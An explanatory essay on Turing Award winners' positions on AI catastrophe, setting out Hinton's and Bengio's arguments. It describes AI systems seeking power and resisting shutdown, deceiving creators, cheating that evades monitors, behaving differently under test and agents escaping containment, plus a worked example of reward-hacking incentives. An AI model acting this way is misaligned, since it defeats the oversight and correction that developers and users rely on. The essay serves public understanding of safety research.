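# Why Turing Award Winners Disagree About AI Catastrophe

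## Which prize-winners have taken a side?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives the Turing Award each year for technical work in computing, and computer scientists generally regard it as the highest honour in their field. Since 2023, several winners have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control over their future. Other winners, including close colleagues of those who give the warning, reject it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio are now among the best-known scientists who warn of these outcomes, while LeCun considers the danger negligible.

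Most people cannot check the arguments about AI catastrophe themselves, so they look to experts. When Turing Award winners contradict one another, it helps to know who has taken which position and in what form, and how many have taken none.

### What the prize rewards and who chooses the winners

ACM named the award after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who precisely defined a computing machine in 1936. The first winner, in 1966, was Alan Perlis, for work on programming techniques. By 2026 there were 81 winners. The latest, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, won the 2025 award for founding work on quantum information. According to NSF's *Pioneers of quantum information science recognized with 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, they devised a way in 1984 for two parties to agree on a secret key by sending particles of light. An eavesdropper has to measure the particles, which disturbs them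 and leaves a trace.

The criteria are narrow. ACM gives the prize for technical contributions "of lasting and major technical importance to the computing field". According to guidance for nominators on the University of Guelph site, the principal claim should be one "outstanding and trend-setting technical achievement", supported by letters from prominent people in the candidate's field. Nominators therefore argue for a past achievement, and nobody involved has to ask whether the candidate is a good judge of how technology will affect society or what machines will be able to do in twenty years.

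A committee of senior researchers chooses the winners, and most regular members serve for about five years. Several past winners have served, including Barbara Liskov, Leslie Valiant, Shafi Goldwasser and Joseph Sifakis, and Avi Wigderson, who won for 2023, joined in 2024. The Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, a current member and a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, joined in 2023, so he was serving when ACM chose Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for the 2024 award. Barto had signed a warning about extinction from AI and Sutton holds a very different view, so that choice doesn't seem to have been a reward for an opinion.

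The winner or winners receive $1 million, all of it from Google. The prize quadrupled to that amount with the 2014 award. One reason for the increase, according to the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, was to make the award more visible. Alexander Wolf, then ACM's president, said the increase put the prize on the same financial level as the world's most prestigious cultural and scientific awards.

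### The winners in the dispute

Six of the people in this dispute won for work on AI. Three of them, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, won for making deep neural networks a critical part of computing. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and deep learning means training a network with many layers of these units on data. Today's chatbots depend on deep learning. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal, and LeCun has long been a professor at New York University.

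Barto and Sutton won for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. ACM (2025) traces the main ideas to a series of papers that the two began publishing in the 1980s. Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, won in 2011 for a calculus of probability and cause, which lets a program reason about uncertain evidence and distinguish an event's causes from things that merely correlate with it.

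Three more winners who have taken a position won for work outside AI. Andrew Yao, now a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, including how a computer can produce numbers that pass for random. Martin Hellman won in 2015, with Whitfield Diffie, for public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. Joseph Sifakis won in 2007, with Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, for model checking, which automatically searches a hardware or software design for states that violate its specification.

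### AI catastrophe, p(doom) and three separate questions

AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. This excludes lost jobs, false news, and even a very deadly attack from which humanity could recover. People could lose control without going extinct, and might survive for centuries in a world they no longer control. Not everyone regards that loss of control as a disaster. Sutton expects digital minds to take over from humans as the leading form of intelligence, a change he calls succession, and he thinks people should prepare for it rather than resist it.

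P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, and people often give the number without saying what event they mean or by what date. The figures Hinton has given over several years refer to different things. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that in 2023 he put the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%, and that he raised the figure a year later. It also reports that in a Guardian interview in the autumn of 2026, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%.

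In September 2026 a BBC presenter asked Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes him as replying, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me". He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Reports differ on who made the original estimate. The News International attributes it to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend) at Anthropic, while 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) attributes it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company.

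In 2026, Hinton put the risk at 10% over the next ten years and at 10% to 20% over several decades. Taken literally, these figures imply that at least half of the danger falls within the first decade. Hinton may well believe that, since he told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and that he now thinks it could come in ten years or less. But he gave the two numbers in answer to different questions, and he does not treat either as the result of a calculation.

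Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had complained in September that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied, 凤凰网 reports, that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to a car that nobody would get into after hearing it had a 10% chance of overturning. This is a reasonable defence of giving a number, though it concedes part of Huang's point. But Hinton also told the BBC that an estimate of only 1% would be silly, which is in tension with his view that nobody can estimate the probability. To rule out a low value, he must be relying on a judgment that the number does not explain.

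Much of the confusion comes from merging the questions of whether AI can cause a catastrophe, how likely that is and over what period, and what governments and companies should do about it. Answering one does not settle the others. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still consistently want governments to make preventing it a priority. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can oppose a ban on advanced AI because they think no state could enforce it, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

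### What the winners have signed

Much of the public record consists of joint statements. They bear on different questions among the three, so signing one is not equivalent to signing another.

The best-known public statement is a single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote that they kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Anyone who signs it accepts that extinction from AI is possible and serious enough to deserve attention. It gives no probability, date or policy, so someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% can both sign it without contradiction.

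The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) counts three Turing Award winners among the notable signatories: Hinton, Bengio and Hellman. Five signatories now hold the award. Barto signed before ACM announced his award on 5 March 2025, and the release mentions him only as an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Sifakis is listed as a 2007 Turing Award winner, but the release does not count him. LeCun did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out at the time.

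The second large statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. The signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Hinton, Bengio and Yao among the signatories and puts the total at almost 65,000.

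Signing the 2025 statement is a firmer commitment on policy than signing the 2023 sentence, but it is weaker evidence of a belief in catastrophe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists the dangers its organisers had in mind. The list begins with economic displacement, includes the loss of civil liberties and risks to national security, and ends with human extinction. A person could sign because of any one of these. The signatories also differ over what they are asking for. Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

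In his comment for the release, Bengio wrote that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and that researchers must first learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether the harm comes from the system's own aims or from a malicious user. He did not give a probability or use the word extinction. He leaves open that superintelligence might one day be safe to build, as does the call, since its proposed prohibition would end once its two conditions are met.

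The longest-running effort with prize-winners at its centre is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint texts. Bengio and Yao convened the first, with Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The participants called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

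At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists were more specific and proposed red lines for AI. They said nobody should build systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They compared the task with the scientific and diplomatic cooperation that helped avert nuclear war between the superpowers. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

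The third statement, from Venice in September 2024, has the plainest language about catastrophe. Its signatories wrote that loss of human control, or malicious use, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI could soon be beyond our control*), and that such risks could arrive at any time. They wanted each country to set up an authority that could respond to AI incidents. Eventually, they wanted an international body that would make states adopt minimum precautions, including model registration and agreed tripwires. They also asked for funding for research on verifying that developers and states keep their safety promises.

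Yao and Bengio signed the texts from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. Hinton and Yao also attended the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, where participants concluded that some AI systems already have the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS marks neither Hinton nor Yao as a signatory of the Shanghai text, but its record looks incomplete because it marks only one person, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying.

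Yao's involvement is evidence against the idea that only a few Western deep-learning researchers are alarmed about AI. He is a theorist who works in China, and he helped found the meetings. He signed a general call for research in 2023 and a call for prohibition two years later. The statements he signed include no probability, and they don't make clear whether he thinks catastrophe is likely or merely possible and neglected.

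On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, campaigners released an appeal asking governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The campaign says its supporters include 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Four of them hold the Turing Award: Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Sifakis.

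The text covers concerns ranging from engineered pandemics and mass unemployment to the difficulty of keeping meaningful human control over AI, and the organisers stress that the campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Sifakis had signed the extinction sentence two years earlier, so this is his second public commitment. It adds little for the others, who had already signed stronger or more detailed texts. Bengio also gave a keynote in New York that week, at a meeting held alongside the General Assembly. According to Communications of the ACM, he spoke about the hazards of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

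### The positions side by side

A signature, an interview and a stated probability are very different kinds of evidence. In the table, "signature" means the person signed a text that someone else may have drafted, and "interview" means the person spoke in their own words.

| Prize-winner | Award, and field | Public position on AI catastrophe | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2018, deep learning | A serious risk, perhaps 10% to 20% in the coming decades | Stated probability, interviews, signatures | Latest November 2026 |
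| Yoshua Bengio | 2018, deep learning | A serious risk; prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | Stated probability, signatures, speeches, written comments | Latest signature October 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | 2018, deep learning | The danger is negligible | Interviews and online posts; no signature in 2023 | 2023 onwards |
| Richard Sutton | 2024, reinforcement learning | Digital minds will probably succeed humans, and this need not be a catastrophe | Talks and interviews | 2023 onwards |
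| Andrew Barto | 2024, reinforcement learning | Extinction risk deserves global priority | Signature, before he had the prize | May 2023 |
| Judea Pearl | 2011, causal reasoning | Concerned that people may not be able to control the machines they create | Interviews | 2018 onwards |
| Andrew Yao | 2000, theory of computation | Catastrophic risk calls for international action and a prohibition on superintelligence | Signatures; convener of the Dialogues | Latest signature October 2025 |
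| Martin Hellman | 2015, cryptography | Extinction risk deserves global priority | Signature | May 2023 |
| Joseph Sifakis | 2007, model checking | Extinction risk deserves global priority; agree on red lines | Signatures | Latest September 2025 |

Hinton's record is the fullest and most recent. He took part in a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, and *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes his concern that a system may adopt intermediate goals that give it a reason to get rid of people. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that in November he spoke to Channel 4 News about "alien beings" that could threaten mankind and about a coming AI "Chernobyl". The second warning is smaller in scale, because people contained and survived the Chernobyl disaster, so it is not by itself a warning of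 AI catastrophe.

At the other extreme, Hellman's entry depends on a single signature more than three years old. So does Barto's, apart from some remarks around the time of his award. 21CTO's *Why Barto and Sutton Won the 2024 Turing Award* attributes "urgent warnings about AI safety" to both men at that time. These remarks are poor evidence that either man fears catastrophe, because a person can worry about AI safety when companies release products carelessly without expecting anyone to lose control of the future.

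### How sharp is the split?

Discussions of this subject usually name eight Turing Award winners. Six of them (Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Pearl, Yao and Hellman) have voiced serious concern or signed statements expressing it, while LeCun and Sutton reject the alarm. Sifakis is also concerned, which makes the count seven to two. Journalists often present the disagreement as a feud between the winners of the 2018 award, who do split two to one, but in the larger group those who reject the warning are a small minority.

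LeCun and Sutton also reject it for different reasons. LeCun thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. Sutton thinks humans will quite likely cease to be the leading form of intelligence, but he disagrees with Hinton about whether that would be bad. On whether machines could displace humans, Sutton is closer to Hinton than to LeCun. LeCun and Sutton therefore don't belong in one camp, because LeCun disagrees with Hinton about facts and Sutton disagrees with him about values.

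The six concerned winners are hardly more uniform in their views. Hinton and Bengio have each given a numerical estimate of the danger, and both have joined Yao in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Barto and Hellman have publicly endorsed only a single sentence. Hellman could think catastrophe very unlikely, and disagree with Bengio about nearly every policy, and still believe everything he has signed.

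The seven-to-two split also counts only the nine winners, out of 81, who have spoken. Many of the other 72 are dead, including early AI pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who died years before the 2023 statement. But plenty are alive and able to express a view.

The prominent names displayed by the Center for AI Safety and the Red Lines campaigners, and the Dialogues' lists of participants, don't include Leslie Valiant and Avi Wigderson (theory of computation), John Hopcroft (algorithms), Adi Shamir and Ron Rivest (cryptography), Vint Cerf (internet protocols) or Robert Metcalfe (the Ethernet network standard). Bennett and Brassard are also missing. Their absence proves little, since almost 65,000 people signed the 2025 statement and the organisers publicised only a few of them. These winners may also have given their views in a lecture or a local newspaper. Still, none of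 them has become a familiar voice on either side.

Winners in AI have taken a side more often than winners in other fields. Going by the award citations, about a dozen of the 81 won for work in AI, and half of these have taken a position: Pearl, the three winners from 2018 and the two from 2024. Minsky, McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who account for most of the rest, died before the present debate. The table lists three of the nearly 70 people who won for other work. Reporters and campaigners tend to approach people whose research produced the technology, who also have more reason to have thought about it. Any count of opinions "among Turing Award winners" therefore mostly reflects the views of machine-learning researchers.

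How winners enter the public record matters as much as their field. Campaigners who draft a warning collect the names of people who agree with it. A winner who thinks the warning is silly can put that on record only by giving an interview or writing an article, which takes more effort than signing. Nobody has measured how much this skews the record, but if, for illustration, winners who worry about catastrophe were three times as likely to appear in it as those who think the danger negligible, an evenly divided group would produce six worried voices for every two dismissive ones. That is the ratio among the eight, so a modest bias of this kind would be enough to make an even split look like a strong majority.

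Other pressures can make prize-winners look less worried than they are. Staff at the Center for AI Safety wrote that they published its one-sentence statement because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a scientist who feared ridicule in 2022 may have said nothing. On leaving Anthropic, Coxon wrote that senior people in the industry choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private, according to 凤凰网. He was describing company staff, not prize-winners, but if retired professors feel even a little of the same pressure, the public record understates their worry. Journalists who want a lively debate also have a reason to quote LeCun beside Hinton each time, which makes the dismissive view look more common among winners than a count of names would.

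The signatures are also not independent of one another. Bengio and Yao helped organise the Dialogues whose texts they signed, and the same few people (Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell) recur from one document to the next. Bengio signed the 2023 sentence, the 2025 prohibition, the Red Lines appeal and three texts from the Dialogues, which shows that he holds his view firmly, but he should be counted only once. Winners who signed a single time, such as Hellman, are in one respect more informative because they were not among the organisers, though they have said far less publicly about their views.

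A survey that asked all living winners the same dated, clearly defined questions would avoid most of these difficulties. It would have to ask separately whether catastrophe is possible, how probable it is by a given year, and what governments should do. It would also have to allow the answer "I don't know", which may well be the most common one among people who won for databases, compilers or computer graphics.

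## Why do Hinton and Bengio fear catastrophe?

Hinton and Bengio have explained their fears at greater length than the other winners who signed the warnings. Both developed these fears after decades of trying to make neural networks work better. They reach similar conclusions, but Hinton starts by comparing computers with brains, while Bengio starts with the way companies train AI systems and has proposed a different way to train them.

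### Two changes of mind

Hinton's views changed in early 2023. Fortune reported that in May he said he had "suddenly switched" his opinion on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he thought they were already very close. He left Google that month so he could speak freely.

Hinton has given two causes for his change of mind. One was PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a sign of real understanding. The other was his own research into running neural networks on cheap analog hardware that would use about as little power as a brain, an idea he discussed in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). What such a network learned would be lost when its hardware failed, much as a person's knowledge is lost at death. Thinking about that drawback convinced him that he had underrated ordinary digital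 computers.

Bengio began to fear catastrophe because of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, he recalled realising that "things were moving a lot faster than my colleagues and I had anticipated". In the spring of 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and told the BBC he felt "lost" about his life's work. On 23 May he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), an early version of his argument.

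Hinton and Bengio revised their estimates of how soon machines would be capable enough for the argument about machines' goals to matter. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published that argument in 2008, and neither man says that a new one changed his mind.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton has made his case mostly in lectures and interviews. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Engineers can copy a digital neural network exactly and combine what all the copies learn, and nobody can do this with brains.
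2. AI systems will therefore probably become much more intelligent than people, perhaps within a decade.
3. A system that pursues goals will form subgoals, and gaining control helps with almost any goal.
4. There is very little precedent for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.
5. So unless someone learns how to build systems that do not want control, there is a serious chance that they will take it.

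### How copies pool what they learn

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training changes these numbers a little at a time. Engineers can load identical weights onto thousands of machines and give each copy different material. Each copy calculates how its material would change every weight, the machines average the changes, and all the copies apply the average. If two copies have a weight of 0.50, and one copy's material would raise it by 0.04 while the other's would lower it by 0.01, both copies change it to 0.515. They remain identical, and each has learned from material that only the other read.

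Unlike copies of a neural network, people cannot share what they learn by exchanging connection strengths, or weights, because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into words, and speech is slow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers convey about 39 bits of information per second. If a network has a trillion weights and each change takes 16 bits, a copy sends 16 trillion bits every time it shares what it has learned. This takes 40 seconds over a link that carries 400 billion bits per second, but would take a person speaking about 13,000 years.

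The comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage. Much of what the copies exchange is noise or repetition, and engineers can compress it heavily with little loss. A sentence also conveys more than its words contain, because it draws on what the listener already knows. But even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, the speaker would still have to talk without a break for 13 years to convey as much.

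A more serious objection is that a system can absorb a great deal of information without being good at reasoning. Networks need to exchange so much information partly because they learn so little from each example. A child masters a language after hearing a tiny fraction of the words used to train a chatbot. Hinton replies that the largest networks hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so their way of learning may be better than the brain's at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. Bengio also says they already hold more knowledge than any individual. This supports the claim that machines will have more knowledge than people and learn faster as a group, but it doesn't show when, or whether, they will also have better judgement.

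Hinton therefore bases his predicted dates more on the pace of recent progress than on the comparison with brains. PPC Land reported that in April 2025 he expected superintelligence within 4 to 19 years. In September 2026 he told ABC Radio in Australia that most experts now expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

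### Why almost any goal could lead to a search for control

A person who wants to go to Europe first has to get to an airport, so reaching the airport becomes a subgoal. Some subgoals help with many different goals. An agent can usually pursue its goal better if it has more money and computing power and nobody can stop it. Almost any goal therefore gives a capable agent reason to seek resources and to stop people from switching it off, a claim philosophers call instrumental convergence.

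Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. Staying on is then the better choice under nine goals out of ten, even though nobody gave the agent the goal of surviving. They proved that in a wide class of environments, most possible goals favour keeping options open in this way.

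In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found only partial support for the claim. An agent with randomly chosen goals would tend to preserve them and favour actions that leave it more choices later. But Gallow found no general tendency to gather resources or self-improve, and he concluded that his findings give at best weak support to the case for catastrophe. Developers also don't choose goals at random, since they train systems to be helpful and accept correction, and they can try to make obedience part of the goal. Even an agent with some reason to seize control may have better reasons not to, if the attempt would probably fail or if cooperating would get it most of what it wants.

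Hinton accepts part of this. In an interview that Ma describes, he imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, he said, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. So he doesn't think a very capable machine would misunderstand its instructions so crudely.

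He does worry that it would take over while carrying them out. He thinks even a benevolent system would often take control if it were much more intelligent than people, because "that's the way to get stuff done". He believes people might be safer with a system whose main concern was human well-being, but he said the main concern of today's systems is achieving whatever goal they are given. As an example, he cited the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

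Hinton's argument therefore depends on developers failing to give future systems the right main concern, and instrumental convergence alone cannot show that they will fail. Specialists disagree about how well developers are doing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones.

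### Can people control something more intelligent than themselves?

When the BBC asked Hinton about the risk in September 2026, he began by saying that people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than they are. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* reports that in December 2024 he told the BBC people would be like three-year-olds beside a future AI. CBS News's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* quotes him comparing humanity to someone raising a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them once it has grown.

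Hinton argues that a misbehaving machine would learn to talk people out of switching it off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*). In 2026 he told the BBC that a system could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", even if it had no ability to act in the physical world.

Less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones, but this is only limited reassurance that people could control a more intelligent AI. Managers direct engineers who are smarter than they are, and a court can jail a brilliant physicist. In these cases, the gap in ability is small, and the physicist still depends on other people for food, money and company. A network running as thousands of copies might depend on people much less.

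The comparison with animals has a different weakness. Chickens had no part in designing humans, but developers design AI systems and can test them thousands of times, examine their internal workings and withdraw them before release. No species dominated by another has had this advantage, and it may be the best reason to think the lack of precedent means little. Its value depends on whether systems behave the same in tests as in use, and some can already detect when they are being tested. According to 凤凰网, Hinton also told the Guardian that people would get no second chance if AI ever took over.

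Hinton's argument requires only that a system have a goal and no aversion to taking control to reach it. He can therefore accept LeCun's best-known objection, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.

### The proposal for maternal instincts

Hinton knows of one familiar case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A baby can get its mother to do most of what it needs because evolution has given her a strong concern for its welfare. In August 2025 he proposed that developers build a similar concern into superintelligent AI. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). Similarly, he told ABC Radio a year later that listing the ways a superintelligence could do harm misses the point, since developers have to make sure it never wants to.

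Hinton has admitted that he doesn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, rejected the idea within days of his proposal and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and their power to act. Her objection is important because a good mother constantly overrules her child, and while children eventually grow up, people in Hinton's picture would not. If AI catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, a world in which AI mothers took good care of us might count as one. Hinton seems willing to give up much of that control so that humanity survives, although most people who sign warnings about AI probably hope to keep both.

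### Hinton's numbers

In a 2025 podcast interview Hinton said that on the question of whether AI would take over, "I just don't know", and then gave a figure of 10% to 20%, according to The Knowledge. Storyboard18 reports that he gave the same figure to CNN in December 2025, and said that he had become more worried because the technology had progressed faster than he expected. The table sets out his public estimates since 2023:

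| Date | What might happen | Period | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None given | About 10% | 凤凰网 |
| December 2024 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | Next 30 years | 10% to 20% | Protothema |
| April 2025 | AI takes control from humans | Eventually | 10% to 20% | CBS News |
| June 2025 | AI wipes people out | None given | 10% to 20% | The Knowledge |
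| December 2025 | AI takes over the world | None given | 10% to 20% | Storyboard18 |
| September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | 10% "not unreasonable", though nobody knows how to estimate it | The News International |
| September 2026 | AI escapes human control | None given | Well above 1% and well below 99% | Wood |
| Autumn 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10% to 20% | 凤凰网 |

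Hinton's figure has barely changed since the end of 2024, although he has said in that time that he is more worried, and he now expects the danger sooner. If the figure reflected his other beliefs, it would probably have risen. In any case, the chance of losing control should be higher than the chance of extinction. He seems to use the number to express a fixed judgement that the risk is serious but far from certain. The wide range he gave ABC Radio expresses that judgement more accurately.

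### Bengio's argument

Bengio cares less about how machines compare with brains. He separates intelligence, which he thinks people could use safely, from agency, meaning the pursuit of goals by acting in the world. His argument can be set out in this way:

1. AI systems are likely to surpass people at most cognitive tasks.
2. Great ability becomes dangerous when a system also has goals of its own, above all a goal of preserving itself.
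3. Today's training methods give systems such goals without anyone having chosen them.
4. Training a system not to misbehave may instead select for one that cheats without detection.
5. Continuing in this way therefore risks a permanent loss of control, and even a small chance of that is too high.

The fullest popular statement of the argument is Bengio's post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which he presents as a set of hypotheses about why AI agents had recently misbehaved. He says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for how trained systems act, and that the argument doesn't require a machine to have feelings or human-like intentions.

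### Where the unwanted goals come from

Bengio explains that companies train a model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote that text in pursuit of their own goals, and the desires to survive and to control one's circumstances are among its most common themes, so a model that imitates it may reproduce those goals too.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Developers reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and giving responses that human raters approve of. Raters often prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth, so models trained on their approval learn to flatter. Bengio offers this as an everyday example of a goal that nobody intended.

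A system trained this way still behaves as if it were seeking rewards after training ends. Bengio argues that if it also plans well, it will tend to find the same useful steps that Hinton describes, such as staying in operation and gaining control. Agents with overlapping goals also benefit from coordinating.

A sceptic can argue that a chatbot pleading for its life is only playing a part it has read in novels. Bengio's point about shorthand answers much of this objection, because if a system copies itself to another computer, the copy exists even if the system was only imitating a character. The objection is stronger against the idea of a lasting goal. A model that plays one character today may play a different one tomorrow, and a takeover would presumably need persistence over weeks or months. According to 董's article *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, on a Chinese financial news site, Bengio thinks that agents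 can already plan over days or weeks.

董 also reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, blamed the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 on weak containment rather than an inner push towards autonomy. The two explanations are compatible, since poor containment accounts for how the agents got out, while Bengio is asking why they looked for a way out. But Gomez's view implies an easier remedy. If better containment would reliably stop such agents, companies could keep their present training methods.

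Bengio has become more confident that his early fears were justified. In early 2026 he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By September, he was calling recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of losing control (*AI Is at a Turning Point*, 2026).

### Does training reward undetected cheating?

According to 董's paraphrase, Bengio also claims in his September post that companies trying to correct bad behaviour may only be hiding the problem, because they end up rewarding and selecting AI systems that cheat without being caught.

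A simple example shows how this could happen. An agent earns 1 point for completing a task. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time and cheating succeeds 90% of the time. A monitor detects a fifth of all cheating, and the penalty is 2 points. Honest work earns 0.4 points on average, and cheating earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If developers improve the monitor until it detects half of all cheating, cheating earns −0.1 on average, less than honest work. But if the agent finds a way to cheat that the improved monitor detects only a fifth of the time, cheating earns 0.5 again. The penalties discourage only the cheating that the monitor detects. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal analysis of such incentives.

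This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that an agent will discover the undetected method and learn it as a separate habit. Penalties for the cheating that developers catch might instead teach it a general rule against cheating. There is also some evidence that agents cheat because their instructions are unclear. In the coding tasks of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a test contradicted the written specification, and five of seven models usually cheated to satisfy the test. After the researchers added one sentence saying which had priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts.

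That is encouraging for conflicts that developers can foresee. It doesn't fully answer Bengio, because he worries most about situations that nobody foresaw, and because an agent may learn to obey only when it recognises the kind of setting in which developers check its obedience. His argument gives reasons to worry that a rule against cheating won't carry over to settings without such checks, but this is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

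### Scientist AI

Bengio believes the danger comes from combining intelligence with agency, so he suggests that developers could build the intelligence without the agency. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without trying to bring anything about. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely, and to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to build Scientist AI. Fortune (2025) reports that LawZero's models would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definitive answer.

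Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in three steps. In the first, software labels the training material so that the system treats most text as a record of what somebody claimed. For example, "This company's drug is safe" becomes "the company stated, on this date, that its drug is safe". The system then treats an author's goals and opinions as facts to explain, and has less reason to adopt them as its own.

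Next, developers train a Predictor, a model that estimates how probable a statement is, given the evidence and some starting assumptions. The effects of its answers must never influence its training. For example, a system rewarded when its forecasts of bank failures come true would learn to make alarming forecasts, because publicly predicting a failure may lead customers to withdraw their money and cause one. A Predictor that learns only from a fixed set of data never receives that reward.

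In the last step, a guardrail compares the estimated probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it stays silent. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of harm is 0.1% after silence and 1% after an answer, the difference is about 2.3. The system withholds the answer whenever the difference exceeds a limit the developers set. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, would do any planning a task needed.

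Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors would do this and that nothing in the training makes them more likely.

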